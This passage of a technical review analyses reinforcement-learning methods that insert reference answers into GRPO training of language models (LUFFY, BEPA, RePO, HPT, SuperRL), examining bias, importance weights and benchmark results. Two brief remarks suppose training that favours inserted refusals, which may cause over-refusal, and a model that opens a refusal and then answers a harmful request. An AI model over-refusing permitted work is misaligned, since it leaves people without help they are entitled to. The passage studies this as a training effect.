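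The constant 0.1 is an empirical choice. Yan and colleagues tried values between 0.05 and 0.5 and found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy, which clearly declined on either side. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), an independent reproduction, also settled on 0.1 after trying 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. A smaller constant increases the push on the rarest tokens but can reduce it on more common ones. With a constant of 0.01, a token with probability 0.001 gets a push of 0.083, more than eight times what it gets with 0.1, but the push on a token with probability 0.1 falls from 0.225 to 0.074.

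### Results on mathematics

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps of 128 problems, so training used each trace about 1.4 times on average. The comparison run used ordinary on-policy GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, the same problems and the same reward. LUFFY averaged 50.1 across six mathematics benchmarks, and the GRPO run averaged 45.5. The gain was largest on OlympiadBench, where LUFFY scored 57.2% and the GRPO run 46.8%. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, LUFFY scored lower than the GRPO run, at 37.5% compared with 39.3%.

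Yan and colleagues found in a significance test that LUFFY was reliably better than all the baselines. The test resampled the results, so it does not measure variation between training runs. The score of 50.1 is also the best in their comparison of shaping constants, which suggests they chose the constant on the same benchmarks they report. This probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on fresh problems.

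They also switched the components on and off separately:

| Training recipe | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, eight rollouts | 45.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO with shaping | 42.0 |
| Ordinary GRPO without clipping | 44.9 |
| Plain mixing of trace and rollouts | 44.4 |
| Mixing with shaping | 47.8 |
| Mixing with shaping, without clipping of rollouts | 50.1 |

Plain mixing improved quickly at first, but it lost its lead over the on-policy run and finished 1.1 points behind. Inserting a successful answer is therefore not enough by itself to beat GRPO on these problems. Shaping added 3.4 points, and removing the clip from the rollouts as well added 2.3. Neither change helped without the trace, so the gain is unlikely to come merely from a better way of training on rollouts.

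The last step removes the clip on the rollout terms, which the objective above still includes. Yan and colleagues removed it because it was active more often under LUFFY than in ordinary GRPO and could limit learning from the traces. How much this helps is uncertain. In an earlier version of their paper, plain mixing scores 43.2, adding shaping raises the score to 48.7, and also removing the clip raises it to 49.6, a further gain of 0.9 points. They did not report a run that mixed in the traces and removed the clip without adding shaping.

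The advertised gains are larger than those over their own on-policy run. In the published abstract, Yan and colleagues claim more than 6.4 points on mathematics and 6.2 points on tasks outside it, both in comparison with earlier systems. On three benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, LUFFY averaged 57.8. The 6.2 points are its lead over OpenReasoner-Zero, a model from another group, which averaged 51.6. Their own on-policy run averaged 57.3, half a point less than LUFFY, and was ahead on two of the three benchmarks:

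| Benchmark | LUFFY | Their on-policy run |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-c, school science questions | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| GPQA-diamond, graduate-level science | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic exam questions | 53.0 | 49.3 |

Learning from DeepSeek-R1's traces clearly improved the model's mathematics, the subject the traces covered. There is little evidence that the benefit extends to other subjects, though the traces did no overall harm on these three tests.

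### How closely the model copies the teacher

Early in training, LUFFY's answers grew longer, approaching the length of the traces, and its rewards dipped. Later its rewards rose above those of the on-policy run. Yan and colleagues read this as a shift from imitation to the model's own exploration, which one would expect from the changing advantages.

Yan and colleagues also used BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, to measure how closely the trained models' answers to 1,000 new problems resembled DeepSeek-R1's. The on-policy model scored 8.8, LUFFY 44.8 and a model trained with SFT on the same traces 57.5. LUFFY's score was about three-quarters of the way from the on-policy model's to the SFT model's, although the paper calls its imitation selective. Giving the rarest tokens small weights evidently did not prevent a large change in style. Most tokens in a trace may not be that rare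 for a mathematics model, and a token that is rare at first can become more likely as the model learns from similar passages in other traces.

LUFFY's answers averaged 2,832 tokens, compared with 4,646 for the SFT model, whose wrong answers were often especially long. When Yan and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, LUFFY solved more competition problems within eight attempts, while the SFT model solved fewer. When they added a log-likelihood loss on the trace to GRPO with seven rollouts, answer length rose sharply early on and eventually exceeded that of the traces. LUFFY also scored higher than SFT on the mathematics benchmarks, though that comparison depends on how well the researchers ran the SFT baseline.

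Shaping does not guarantee stable training. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reproduced LUFFY for reasoning in several domains, and these runs often did worse than their on-policy counterparts and collapsed partway through training. The paper attributes this to the large difference between the teacher's text and the model's own. Because the paper proposes a competing method, its LUFFY runs may have been tuned less carefully. However, their entropy, response length and distance from the starting model all became unstable, and inspection of the outputs confirmed the collapse.

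### Weaker models and harder problems

LUFFY also beat on-policy training on two other Qwen models. The six-benchmark average rose from 30.0 to 38.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 35.2 to 40.7 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. These models could presumably solve a fair number of the training problems, so the results are weak evidence of how well LUFFY works on prompts where every rollout fails.

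The experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics, comes closer to that case. Yan and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the length of DeepSeek-R1's correct solution. Their easy set contained 7,300 problems with solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, and their hard set contained 25,400 problems with solutions of up to 4,000. On the hard set, the reward in on-policy training fell to zero, which means every response in every group failed. With LUFFY, the reward rose on the same problems.

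This is the paper's best evidence that an inserted answer can keep training going when the model's own attempts no longer provide a signal. But the reward must have started above zero before falling to it, so the model could solve some of these problems before training. Unstable training may have destroyed that ability in the on-policy run, and the traces may have helped by preventing this. The experiment does not show that LUFFY can teach a model to solve problems it almost never solves before training.

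Llama's benchmark scores after training on the easy set are also modest. LUFFY averaged 13.2, compared with 9.6 for on-policy training. Meta's instruction-trained version of the model averaged 17.1.

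## Which bias comes with an inserted answer?

Reinforcement learning aims to raise the expected reward of the model's own responses. An update's bias is the difference between its average value and the gradient of that expected reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, the expected reward is the success rate p, and its gradient is p times the average log-probability gradient of successful responses. This gradient is close to zero on a prompt the model almost never solves. An unbiased update must also average close to zero there, whether the model wrote the text or it was inserted, so an inserted answer can teach the model quickly only if the update is biased.

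In the earlier example with three possible responses, the safe reply had a probability of 0.001. The true gradient raises its logit by 0.000999, while SFT on the safe reference raises it by 0.999. The SFT update is nearly all bias, but it points in the same direction as the true gradient because there is only one safe reply. If there were several, the true gradient would raise each one's logit in proportion to its current probability, while SFT would raise only the inserted reply's logit and lower the others.

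### The correct weight is almost zero

Importance sampling is the standard way to remove the bias. The correct weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' importance ratios, where each ratio is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the source. For a 500-token response, a ratio of 0.99 per token gives a weight of 0.007, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 10⁻²³. LUFFY's traces can be 8,192 tokens long, and at that length even a ratio of 0.99 per token gives about 10⁻³⁶.

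The weighted average is still correct in principle, because a few responses have very large weights that make up for the many small ones. Suppose a response consists of 500 choices between two tokens. The source picks each token half the time, and the policy prefers one of them by 55% to 45%. A typical response from the source has a weight of about 0.08, although the average weight is 1. *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance of the weight equals the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. In this example it is about 144, so the trainer would need roughly 145 times as many responses for the same precision. A trainer with one reference per prompt will almost always get a response with a small weight.

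Importance sampling also requires a source that can produce every response the policy can. Han and Hu (2026) state this condition in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, and a single stored solution violates it. Dong and colleagues calculate that the estimate then misses the expected reward from all the responses the source cannot produce. On a prompt the model never solves, this loss is minor because those responses contribute at most p, and the tiny weight on the reference is the bigger problem.

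### Changing the weight

To get a usable signal, the trainer has to drop or alter the weight, which turns the update into a form of weighted imitation. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites SFT as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference exactly and 0 for anything else, and with the update divided by the policy's probability of the response. *GFT* (2026) derives the same equivalence. *On the Generalization of SFT* blames the division for unstable training and poor generalization, but without it SFT would teach almost nothing on an unsolved prompt, because the policy's small probability of producing the reference would shrink the update.

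A trainer can also treat the reference as the model's own writing by putting the policy's earlier probability in the denominator of the ratio, which then starts at 1. For a token with a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the teacher, the correct ratio is 0.002, so this choice gives the token 500 times the correct weight. *REX-RAG* (2025), which trains models to reason with retrieved documents, expresses the resulting bias as the difference between the two ratios.

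Dong and colleagues propose a compromise, using the average of the teacher's and the policy's earlier probabilities as the denominator. The token in the example then gets a weight of 0.004. They prove that the bias of this estimator stays bounded, whereas the bias from using only the policy's earlier probability can grow without limit. But the bound also limits what the method can do for an unsolved prompt. If the weight applies to whole responses, the estimate can be at most twice the true expected reward, so it stays near zero when the expected reward is near zero.

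In practice, their method and LUFFY both weight each token separately, so a long reference has many moderate weights instead of one tiny product. Han and Hu explain that the token ratio adjusts for how likely the policy is to choose the next token, but not for the text before it, which still comes from the source. The update also values each token by what happens when the source continues the response. After a harmful request, the opening words of a refusal look valuable because the teacher always finishes the refusal, but the model might write the same opening and then answer the request anyway.

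This approximation is well founded when the source is close to the policy, and PPO relies on it. An update on a distant teacher's text can improve the model's next-token choices on that text without improving the responses the model writes from scratch.

### LUFFY's convergence theorem

Yan and colleagues say mixed-policy GRPO has a theoretically guaranteed convergence rate. Their theorem assumes a smooth objective, bounded gradients and importance weights that stay between two positive limits. Under these assumptions, the smallest expected squared gradient reached in K steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. Training therefore approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

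This guarantee has little value for a model that always fails, because the gradient of its success rate is already close to zero. In the three-response example, before any training, the model violates the rule 999 times in 1,000, but the squared length of the gradient is only about 0.0000015, so the model is already nearly at a stationary point.

The proof also has a gap, because it takes the weight out of the average as if the weight were unrelated to the gradient it multiplies. Suppose the objective averages two training problems with gradients of +3 and −1, so the true gradient is +1. If their weights are 0.1 and 1, the average step is (0.3 − 1)/2 = −0.35, which lowers the objective. The theorem's assumption about weights allows this case, since both weights are positive and bounded.

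Yan and colleagues say that their results hold for any well-defined teacher distribution, and that setting the teacher's probability to 1 for every token preserves the guarantees. A teacher with those probabilities would always write exactly the same trace. If a dataset contained two traces for one problem that diverged after the same opening, both next tokens would get a probability of 1, but the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1. LUFFY avoids this contradiction by using one trace per problem, but the teacher then gives zero probability to the model's other responses, so the coverage condition fails.

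With whole-response weights, such a teacher would turn the objective into the probability of reproducing the trace word for word. LUFFY instead sums token weights. Before shaping, its objective for a trace is proportional to the expected number of tokens the model would predict correctly, each given the preceding trace tokens. A stationary point of this objective is not necessarily a stationary point of the success rate.

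The assumption of bounded weights is also harder to justify. Setting the teacher probability to 1 makes each weight equal to the policy's probability for the token, which cannot exceed 1 but can be very close to 0. The theorem's bound grows with the square root of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit, so a single token with a probability of one in a million makes the bound 1,000 times looser. The theorem assumes that clipping keeps the weights within these limits, but LUFFY does not clip the trace.

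The case for policy shaping has a similar problem. Yan and colleagues argue informally that shaping reduces the variance of the weights, assuming that the unshaped weights average 1. When no weight can exceed 1, they can average 1 only if the model already assigns probability 1 to every trace token. These problems don't contradict LUFFY's benchmark results, but the theorem doesn't support those results.

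### The shifted baseline

The reference also changes the advantages of the model's own responses, because its reward enters the group mean. If one of seven responses succeeds, the mean is 1/7 without the reference and 2/8 with it, so the successful response's advantage falls from 0.857 to 0.75. The values in the table are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Successes among seven rollouts | Each success, without → with reference | Each failure, without → with reference | Reference |
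|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 → −0.125 | +0.875 |
| 1 | +0.857 → +0.75 | −0.143 → −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 3 | +0.571 → +0.5 | −0.429 → −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | +0.143 → +0.125 | −0.857 → −0.875 | +0.125 |

The model gets less credit for its own success, but the larger penalties on failures make up for it, so this is not a second bias. By the score-function identity, a baseline that doesn't depend on the response has no effect on the expected update. A group mean depends slightly on the response because it includes that response's own reward, but Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and treats the factor as a change in learning rate.

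Adding a reference to every group changes this factor from 6/7 to 7/8, so the expected update from each rollout grows by about 2% but keeps the same direction. The shift also adds noise, particularly when every rollout fails.

This holds more generally with pass-or-fail rewards, because the average gradients of successes and failures point in opposite directions. As long as successes have positive advantages and failures negative ones, the expected update from the rollouts on one prompt points towards a higher success rate. Changing the baseline or dividing by the standard deviation affects only the size of this update.

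The combined gradient over many prompts can still change direction if the gradient's size changes more for some prompts than for others. This happens when the trainer inserts a reference only after all seven rollouts fail. The factor on the expected gradient then rises from 0.857 to 0.982 for prompts with a success rate near zero, but barely changes for those the model solves half the time. Training therefore gives somewhat more weight to hard prompts, even before the model learns anything from the reference's text.

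Clipping can change the direction of the update on a single prompt. Han and Hu show that once the trainer clips or truncates the importance ratios, the ratio-weighted gradients no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. This does not affect the first update on fresh rollouts, where all the ratios are 1, but it can affect later updates on those rollouts.

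Any change in the baseline also changes how strongly the model imitates the reference. The policy did not sample the reference, so the reference's gradient doesn't average to zero under the policy.

A trainer can avoid the shift by comparing the model's rollouts only with one another. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this and credits an expert-guided response with its reward minus the rollouts' mean reward. The lone successful rollout then keeps its advantage of 0.857 before standardization. When all the rollouts fail, they get no penalty, and the whole update comes from the guided response.

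### Bias in groups without a reference

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, find that on hard prompts, mixed groups in ordinary GRPO, those with both successes and failures, overestimate the success rate on average. They look only at mixed groups because the others have no effect. Leaving out the groups with no successes makes the average success rate too high. If the true rate is 0.1, mixed groups of eight have an average success rate of 0.176. If the true rate is below 1/8, every mixed group of eight overestimates it, because each has at least one success.

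A correct answer to a hard prompt therefore gets too little credit, with an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.9 at a success rate of 0.1. On easy prompts, wrong answers get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues argue that this bias makes a model learn too little from hard prompts, so their remedy gives those prompts more weight. They report consistent improvements on five mathematics benchmarks.

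The title overstates the theorem. Yang and colleagues state that the error averages zero over all groups, including those without differences in reward. The drop from 0.9 to 0.79 is the factor of 7/8 that comes from including the response's own reward in the mean. Across all groups, this factor is the same for every prompt, so it does not bias the expected update against hard prompts. The remedy probably helps because giving hard prompts extra weight is useful in itself.

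An inserted reference gives a rare success even less credit. A single success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of 0.875, but among seven rollouts and a reference it gets 0.75. The expected push per rollout is the same in both cases, but with the reference, about a seventh of the push on a very hard prompt comes from penalties on failures, which are a much noisier source of information than successes.

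### Guarantees for text from another source

Some theoretical work instead studies when updates on off-policy text still improve the policy. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) includes closeness to the demonstrations in the objective, alongside the success rate, so imitation no longer counts as bias. This is coherent, but the trainer has to decide how much reward to give up for closeness. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) notes that a rigorous account of how the two kinds of update trade bias against variance is still largely missing.

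The pairwise derivation by Yao and colleagues justifies applying the GRPO update to a reference without an importance weight, but the resulting policy can still be poor. In their example, three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. They appear in the data with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.58. Multiplying each action's advantage by its frequency gives −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The policy converges to the second action because it is more common in the data than the third, even though the third has a higher reward.

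An inserted refusal could play the same role. If it appears in every group while a more helpful safe reply rarely does, training favours the refusal, which may contribute to over-refusal.

Based on their analysis, Yao and colleagues recommend limiting how far each update can move the policy, and deliberately choosing or weighting the training data. Their experiments on grade-school word problems support the first recommendation, since training collapsed without clipping, while removing the importance ratio made almost no difference. But they trained on data from older versions of the same model and left expert data to future work.

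Inserting a chosen reference follows the second recommendation, but the first is harder to follow when the model almost never writes that reference. With the usual clipping limit, a token with probability 0.001 would need about 34 rounds to reach 0.5 if each round raised its probability exactly to the limit. The model can learn faster from LUFFY's unclipped references, but with less protection against unstable updates.

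Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove a lower bound on how much an off-policy update improves the reward:

improvement ≥ L − 2 × (1 − σ)/σ × TV(new policy, source) − 2 × TV(current policy, source)

L is the new policy's average standardized advantage, estimated from the source's responses with importance weights. σ is the standard deviation of the source's rewards, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Mroueh and colleagues conclude that training improves the policy if the source stays close to it and the rewards vary. They used recent versions of the model as the source and found that this worked at least as well as on-policy GRPO.

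As stated, the bound never guarantees an improvement for rewards between 0 and 1. L cannot exceed TV(new policy, source)/σ, and σ cannot exceed 0.5, so the penalties are always at least as large as L (ignoring a tiny constant that the method adds to the variance). But the factors of 2 are larger than such rewards require, and replacing them with 1 gives a valid bound that can be positive.

A reference answer that the model never samples fails both conditions if the teacher alone is the source. The distance between teacher and policy is close to 1, and a teacher that is always right produces rewards with no variance. Both conditions look much better if the source is the whole mixed group, with seven parts policy and one part teacher. The distance to the current policy is then only 0.125, and the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is 0.33 even when every policy rollout fails.

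Suppose the new policy writes the reference with probability q and otherwise behaves as before. For any q above 0.125, the tightened bound guarantees an improvement of q − 0.25, which is positive only when q exceeds 0.25. If q starts near zero, training on L does very little to raise it. L weights the reference by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the mixture, which is at most eight times its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the teacher. If the ratio for the teacher is 10⁻²³, a factor of eight makes no practical difference, so a biased update has to teach the model the reference before this guarantee becomes useful.

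## When should an answer be inserted, and in whose words?

When the model never solves a prompt, an inserted answer can teach it something only by biasing the update. If the model occasionally solves the prompt, its own correct responses already give the update a direction, so there is less reason to accept that bias. A trainer can therefore insert the reference only after every rollout has failed. The trainer can also choose a reference that the model might plausibly have written, since much of the trouble with outside text arises because the policy assigns it low probability. In the experiment that comes closest to separating these two changes, waiting until every rollout had failed made almost no difference, while using a more plausible reference helped a good deal.

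### Waiting until every rollout fails

LUFFY adds a reference trace to every group. Under the conditional rule, the trainer samples all G rollouts and replaces one with the reference only if they all fail, so a prompt with success rate p receives a reference with probability (1 − p)^G. In a group of eight, the reference's advantage is 0.875 whenever it appears, without division by the standard deviation. Over many visits to the prompt, it averages 0.875 × (1 − p)^8, compared with 0.875 × (1 − p) under LUFFY.

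| Success rate p | Chance of a reference, G = 8 | Average advantage, conditional rule | Average advantage, every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.003 | 0.44 |

At a success rate of 50%, the trace's average advantage under LUFFY is 128 times what it is under the conditional rule. The conditional rule confines imitation to prompts the model nearly always fails. It needs no schedule because references are inserted less often as the success rate rises. The chance of inserting one falls to one half when the model succeeds about 8% of the time. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes another group-based training method, reports that the share of all-failure groups drops as the policy improves.

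How often the rule inserts a reference also depends on the group size. With 64 rollouts, a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 receives a reference on 4% of visits instead of 66%, because the larger group usually contains at least one success.

For a prompt with a success rate near zero, the two rules are practically the same. Inserting a reference only when every sampled response fails protects the prompts the model can already solve, but it does not make an unlikely reference any easier to learn from.

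### An expert's plan carried out by the model

*From Off-Policy to On-Policy* proposes BEPA, a method that inserts reference answers only under certain conditions and rewords them. BEPA trains UITARS1.5-7B, a model that operates a desktop computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The expert is Agent S2, which uses separate modules to plan, act and locate items on the screen, so its records contain steps that a single model cannot copy directly.

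GPT-4o condenses each of 115 successful Agent S2 runs into a plan in ordinary language. The untrained model then attempts the task with this plan added to its instructions. The 88 attempts that a checking program accepts go into a cache, one per task. During training, the model attempts each task eight times without a plan. If all eight attempts fail and the cache has an entry for the task, the cached success replaces the first failed attempt. If any attempt succeeds, a randomly chosen success becomes the new cache entry.

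The training program treats the cached success as if the current policy had generated it, so its importance ratio starts at 1 and the usual clipping applies. Unlikely tokens then get their full weight at the first update, which they do not under LUFFY's shaping.

The experiments used OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications, with 128 tasks for training and 241 held out. The ablations change the timing and the source of the text:

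| Training recipe | All tasks | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.9% | 55.1% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 23.6% | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| LUFFY | 24.1% | 65.4% | 2.2% |
| Converted expert run, inserted after total failure | 23.9% | 66.5% | 1.3% |
| Re-executed plan, fixed cache | 27.3% | 69.2% | 5.1% |
| Refreshed cache without re-execution | 29.7% | 71.7% | 7.5% |
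| Full BEPA | 32.1% | 73.2% | 10.3% |

The fourth row uses BEPA's timing, but its references are Agent S2's runs with only the action format converted to the model's. It did no better than LUFFY overall. Both improved the model on the training tasks and made it worse on new ones, so conditional insertion alone did not prevent the model from memorizing. When the model carried out the expert's plan itself, its performance on new tasks fell only slightly, and when the cache was also refreshed with later successes, that performance rose. The comparison with LUFFY doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also weight tokens differently.

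The overall improvement is much larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.25 points for BEPA and 2.35 for the converted runs. However, the held-out gain comes from only a few tasks. BEPA solved about 25 of the 241, compared with 13 for GRPO and 3 for the converted runs.

*From Off-Policy to On-Policy* also reports results on 54 tasks that the untrained model had failed five times in a row but solved with a plan. BEPA solved 35.2% of them and GRPO 11.1%. But the untrained model solved 18.5% of them in the main evaluation, so many of these tasks were hard for it but not impossible.

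### How likely the model finds each version

The researchers measured the probability the untrained model gave each token in each kind of text. They compared the distribution of these probabilities for each kind with the distribution for the model's own rollouts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| Text | Tokens with probability below 0.2 | Divergence from own rollouts |
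|---|---|---|
| Agent S2's original runs | 58.3% | 0.204 |
| Converted runs | 32.5% | 0.168 |
| Plans re-executed by the model | 10.5% | 0.153 |
| Cache after refreshing | 19.9% | 0.037 |
| The model's own rollouts | 27.0% | 0 |

Converting the format removed almost half of the unlikely tokens, and re-executing the plan removed most of the rest. The re-executed runs were more predictable than the model's ordinary attempts. When they were the only references, entropy dropped sharply and the model explored less. A good reference therefore seems to be one that is typical of the model's writing, rather than the one with the highest probability.

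These measurements cover only the 19 tasks, out of the group of 54, on which the model later succeeded and refreshed its cache. They probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because they exclude tasks on which the model never succeeded.

### Rewriting a solution

A computer-use plan leaves the model to find each click, but a mathematics reference usually contains the whole solution, so the model can simply rewrite it. In *RePO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the policy a problem with an outside solution and ask it to work through the reasoning again in its own style, without mentioning that it has seen a solution. They strip the formatting markers from the rewrite and score it like any other response. When the share of failures in the group reaches a threshold, the rewrite replaces the lowest-reward rollout.

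GRPO then trains the model on the rewrite as an answer to the problem without the solution. The rewrite is still off-policy, because the model wrote it with the solution in view. Rewriting makes the ordinary sentences more likely under the model, but a key step that the model would not have thought of might still have a very low probability without the solution. In safety training, the same technique could supply a safe reply that the model writes after seeing the rule.

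Xia and colleagues tracked training stability but did not report token probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 18,000 LUFFY training problems whose DeepSeek-R1 solutions were 2,000 to 4,000 tokens long. With LUFFY, the gradients exploded, the reward vanished, and the final model solved no problems in MATH-500, a standard test set. With RePO, training stayed stable and the MATH-500 score rose from 43.6% to 78.2%.

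The training settings probably contributed to such a complete collapse too. Yan and colleagues trained the same model with LUFFY on the full set of 45,000 problems, which includes these, and it did not collapse. Xia and colleagues blame a vocabulary mismatch because, they say, LUFFY has to map the teacher's tokens onto the model's. This explanation is doubtful, because a trainer can split any text into the model's own tokens and LUFFY never uses the teacher's token probabilities. The comparison also lacks an ordinary GRPO run, so it does not show how much the rewritten solutions contributed.

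Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 11,000 graduate-level questions that require knowledge but no calculation, using solutions from a larger model. They then tested it on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. The starting model scored 58.1%. GRPO raised this to 59.2% and RePO to 61.8%, while LUFFY lowered it to 49.8%. On six mathematics benchmarks, RePO was ahead of GRPO on three, level on one and slightly behind on two. Its largest lead on these was 72.5% to 65.8%, on the 2025 AIME, which is a small test.

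Training a 4-billion-parameter model with RePO on solutions from several teachers left its mathematics scores almost unchanged. Its 2025 AIME score was 65.4% before training, 66.1% after RePO and 46.4% after LUFFY. These results are stronger evidence that rewriting prevents damage from outside solutions than that it helps a model learn more from them.

### Reusing the model's own successes

The model's own earlier rollouts are an easier source of familiar text. ARPO, a replay method for computer-use agents, stores successful rollouts for each prompt and inserts one when every response in a later group fails. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* that this cannot help with a prompt the model has never solved.

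Replaying stored successes helps more on other prompts when training returns to them often. After four visits with eight rollouts each, the chance of having stored a success is 1 − (1 − p)^32, where p is the success rate per rollout. This is 28% when p is 0.01 and 3% when p is 0.001. Mao and colleagues found that ARPO noticeably increased the share of useful groups on a set of 3,000 geometry problems but had little effect on sets of 20,000 and 40,000 problems, where each prompt had been visited fewer times.

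Their own method, POPO, replays whole groups instead. It discards every group whose rewards are all equal, then fills the empty places in the batch with the most recent groups whose rewards differ, each with its original prompt. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, POPO scored 60.4%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO and 52.3% for ARPO. Dynamic sampling, the filter from *DAPO*, scored 61.5% but used 877,000 rollouts, against 205,000 for the other three.

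POPO saves computation, but like dynamic sampling, it replaces an unsolved prompt with an easier one. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) also drops all-failure groups before storing rollouts. As a result, neither method can correct a behaviour for which the model has produced no alternative.

The POPO ablations also suggest that a model's own text can soon become too unlike its current output to train on. Replayed rollouts come from a policy only a few steps old, and POPO corrects for the difference by multiplying their loss by the ratio of the current policy's token probabilities to those of the policy that wrote them. Training collapsed when Mao and colleagues left out this correction, and also when they kept it but drew groups at random from a buffer ten times as large. The same problem may partly explain why refreshing helped BEPA, which replays single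 successes without such a correction.

### Switching the loss

A trainer can also leave the group unchanged and change the training objective. HPT, from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, samples eight rollouts and trains on the reference with SFT if all eight fail, or on the rollouts with a GRPO-style update otherwise. The probability of imitating the reference is again (1 − p)^8, but the reference never enters a group and the failed rollouts receive no penalty. Omitting the penalties loses little, because they average out to almost nothing on a prompt with a success rate near zero.

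Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the reference answer has a stronger effect than LUFFY's loss, because log-likelihood greatly raises the probability of unlikely tokens, which LUFFY's shaping barely changes. The researchers compared the two losses on prompts where every sampled response had failed, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and six mathematics benchmarks. SFT averaged 41.9, a LUFFY-style loss 38.1 and a weighted mixture of the two 40.3. This suggests that when imitation is limited to failed prompts, plain imitation works better than a version that learns less from unlikely tokens. However, the test used only one small model, and the LUFFY-style loss also produces smaller updates at the same learning rate, which may explain some of the difference.

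As the formula predicts, HPT's imitation declined during training, with the share of reference data starting high and settling at a low level above zero. The 7-billion-parameter model made this transition sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. HPT beat LUFFY on the larger model, averaging 52.7 against 49.8.

The researchers also tried applying SFT when at most one or two of the model's eight attempts had succeeded, rather than none. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.2, this raises the chance of SFT from 17% to 50% with a threshold of one and 80% with a threshold of two. The average score fell from 41.9 to 38.7 and 39.0, respectively. But they chose the threshold of two for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, so applying SFT only when every attempt fails may not be best for every model.

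Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same switch in *SuperRL*, with a threshold of zero. They trained separately on each of five mathematics datasets and tested each model on seven. SuperRL beat ordinary reinforcement learning in 24 of the 35 combinations of training and test dataset, lost in 10 and tied in one. Training switched to SFT 728 times on the hardest dataset but only 19 times on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. In the two runs whose timing they plotted, most of the SFT updates came in the first 100 steps.

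Half of the ten losses came from training on LIMO, a set of 817 problems chosen for their difficulty. SuperRL also did badly on HiTab, a set of questions about tables, where it scored 18.5%, compared with 30.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 38.6% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues think the switch turned SFT off too early, since one success in the group is enough to do so. On an unfamiliar kind of task, one success can be a misleading sign of competence, because it may be a lucky guess, and even a real success doesn't prove that the model has learned the method.

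### What references cost

All these methods except replay need a successful attempt from another source, and even a strong system may not provide one. Agent S2, the expert in BEPA, completes only 33% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* points out that someone also has to run the expert in the desktop environment and check every attempt, which makes a large collection hard to build. Conditional insertion allows the trainer to wait and request references only for the prompts the model fails. It saves none of this work if the trainer collects all the references in advance, because no one knows beforehand which prompts the model will fail.

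BEPA also obtained no usable reference from 27 of the 115 expert successes, because the model failed those tasks even with the plan. Rewritten or re-executed references are therefore likely to be hardest to obtain for the prompts where the model most needs them.

*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) avoids collecting full solutions by using the correct labels already in its training data. It trains models to label security reports, for example by matching a description of a software flaw to one of 944 standard weakness categories. When none of eight rollouts earns full marks, a slowly updated copy of the model is given the correct label and writes four short explanations that lead to it. The training program rejects explanations that reach the wrong label or reveal that the label was given, then uses SFT to train the model to produce the rest from the original prompt alone. Across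 four models and 12 benchmarks, the method's average score was 4.3 points higher than GRPO's.

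## Can a hint let the model write the successful answer itself?

A trainer can show the model part of a solution, or a plan for one, and let it write the rest. If some of these guided attempts succeed and others fail, GRPO can compare them, and every response in the group is the model's own. The update teaches the model to solve the problem with a hint, but it gets no hint at test time. In three sets of experiments on hard mathematics problems from early 2026, training with hints still increased the share of problems that models solved unaided. The gains over training without hints range from almost nothing to more than ten points on competition benchmarks.

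### Keeping or removing the hint

Suppose the model has written response y to prompt x with hint h in view. The trainer can compute the update in two ways:

hint kept: advantage × gradient of log π(y | x, h)

hint removed: advantage × gradient of log π(y | x)

If the hint stays in the prompt during the update, training is on-policy for the problem plus the hint. The importance ratio starts at 1, and the update points towards a higher success rate on the problem with the hint. The success rate on the original problem may also rise, depending on how the model generalizes.

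Removing the hint trains the unguided behaviour directly, but it makes the response off-policy again. If the model writes a key step with probability 0.3 with the hint and 0.001 without it, training on that step without an importance weight gives it 300 times its correct influence, the same bias as with an inserted answer. The model also sampled the failed responses with the hint, so their gradients under the unguided prompt no longer average out to nearly zero.

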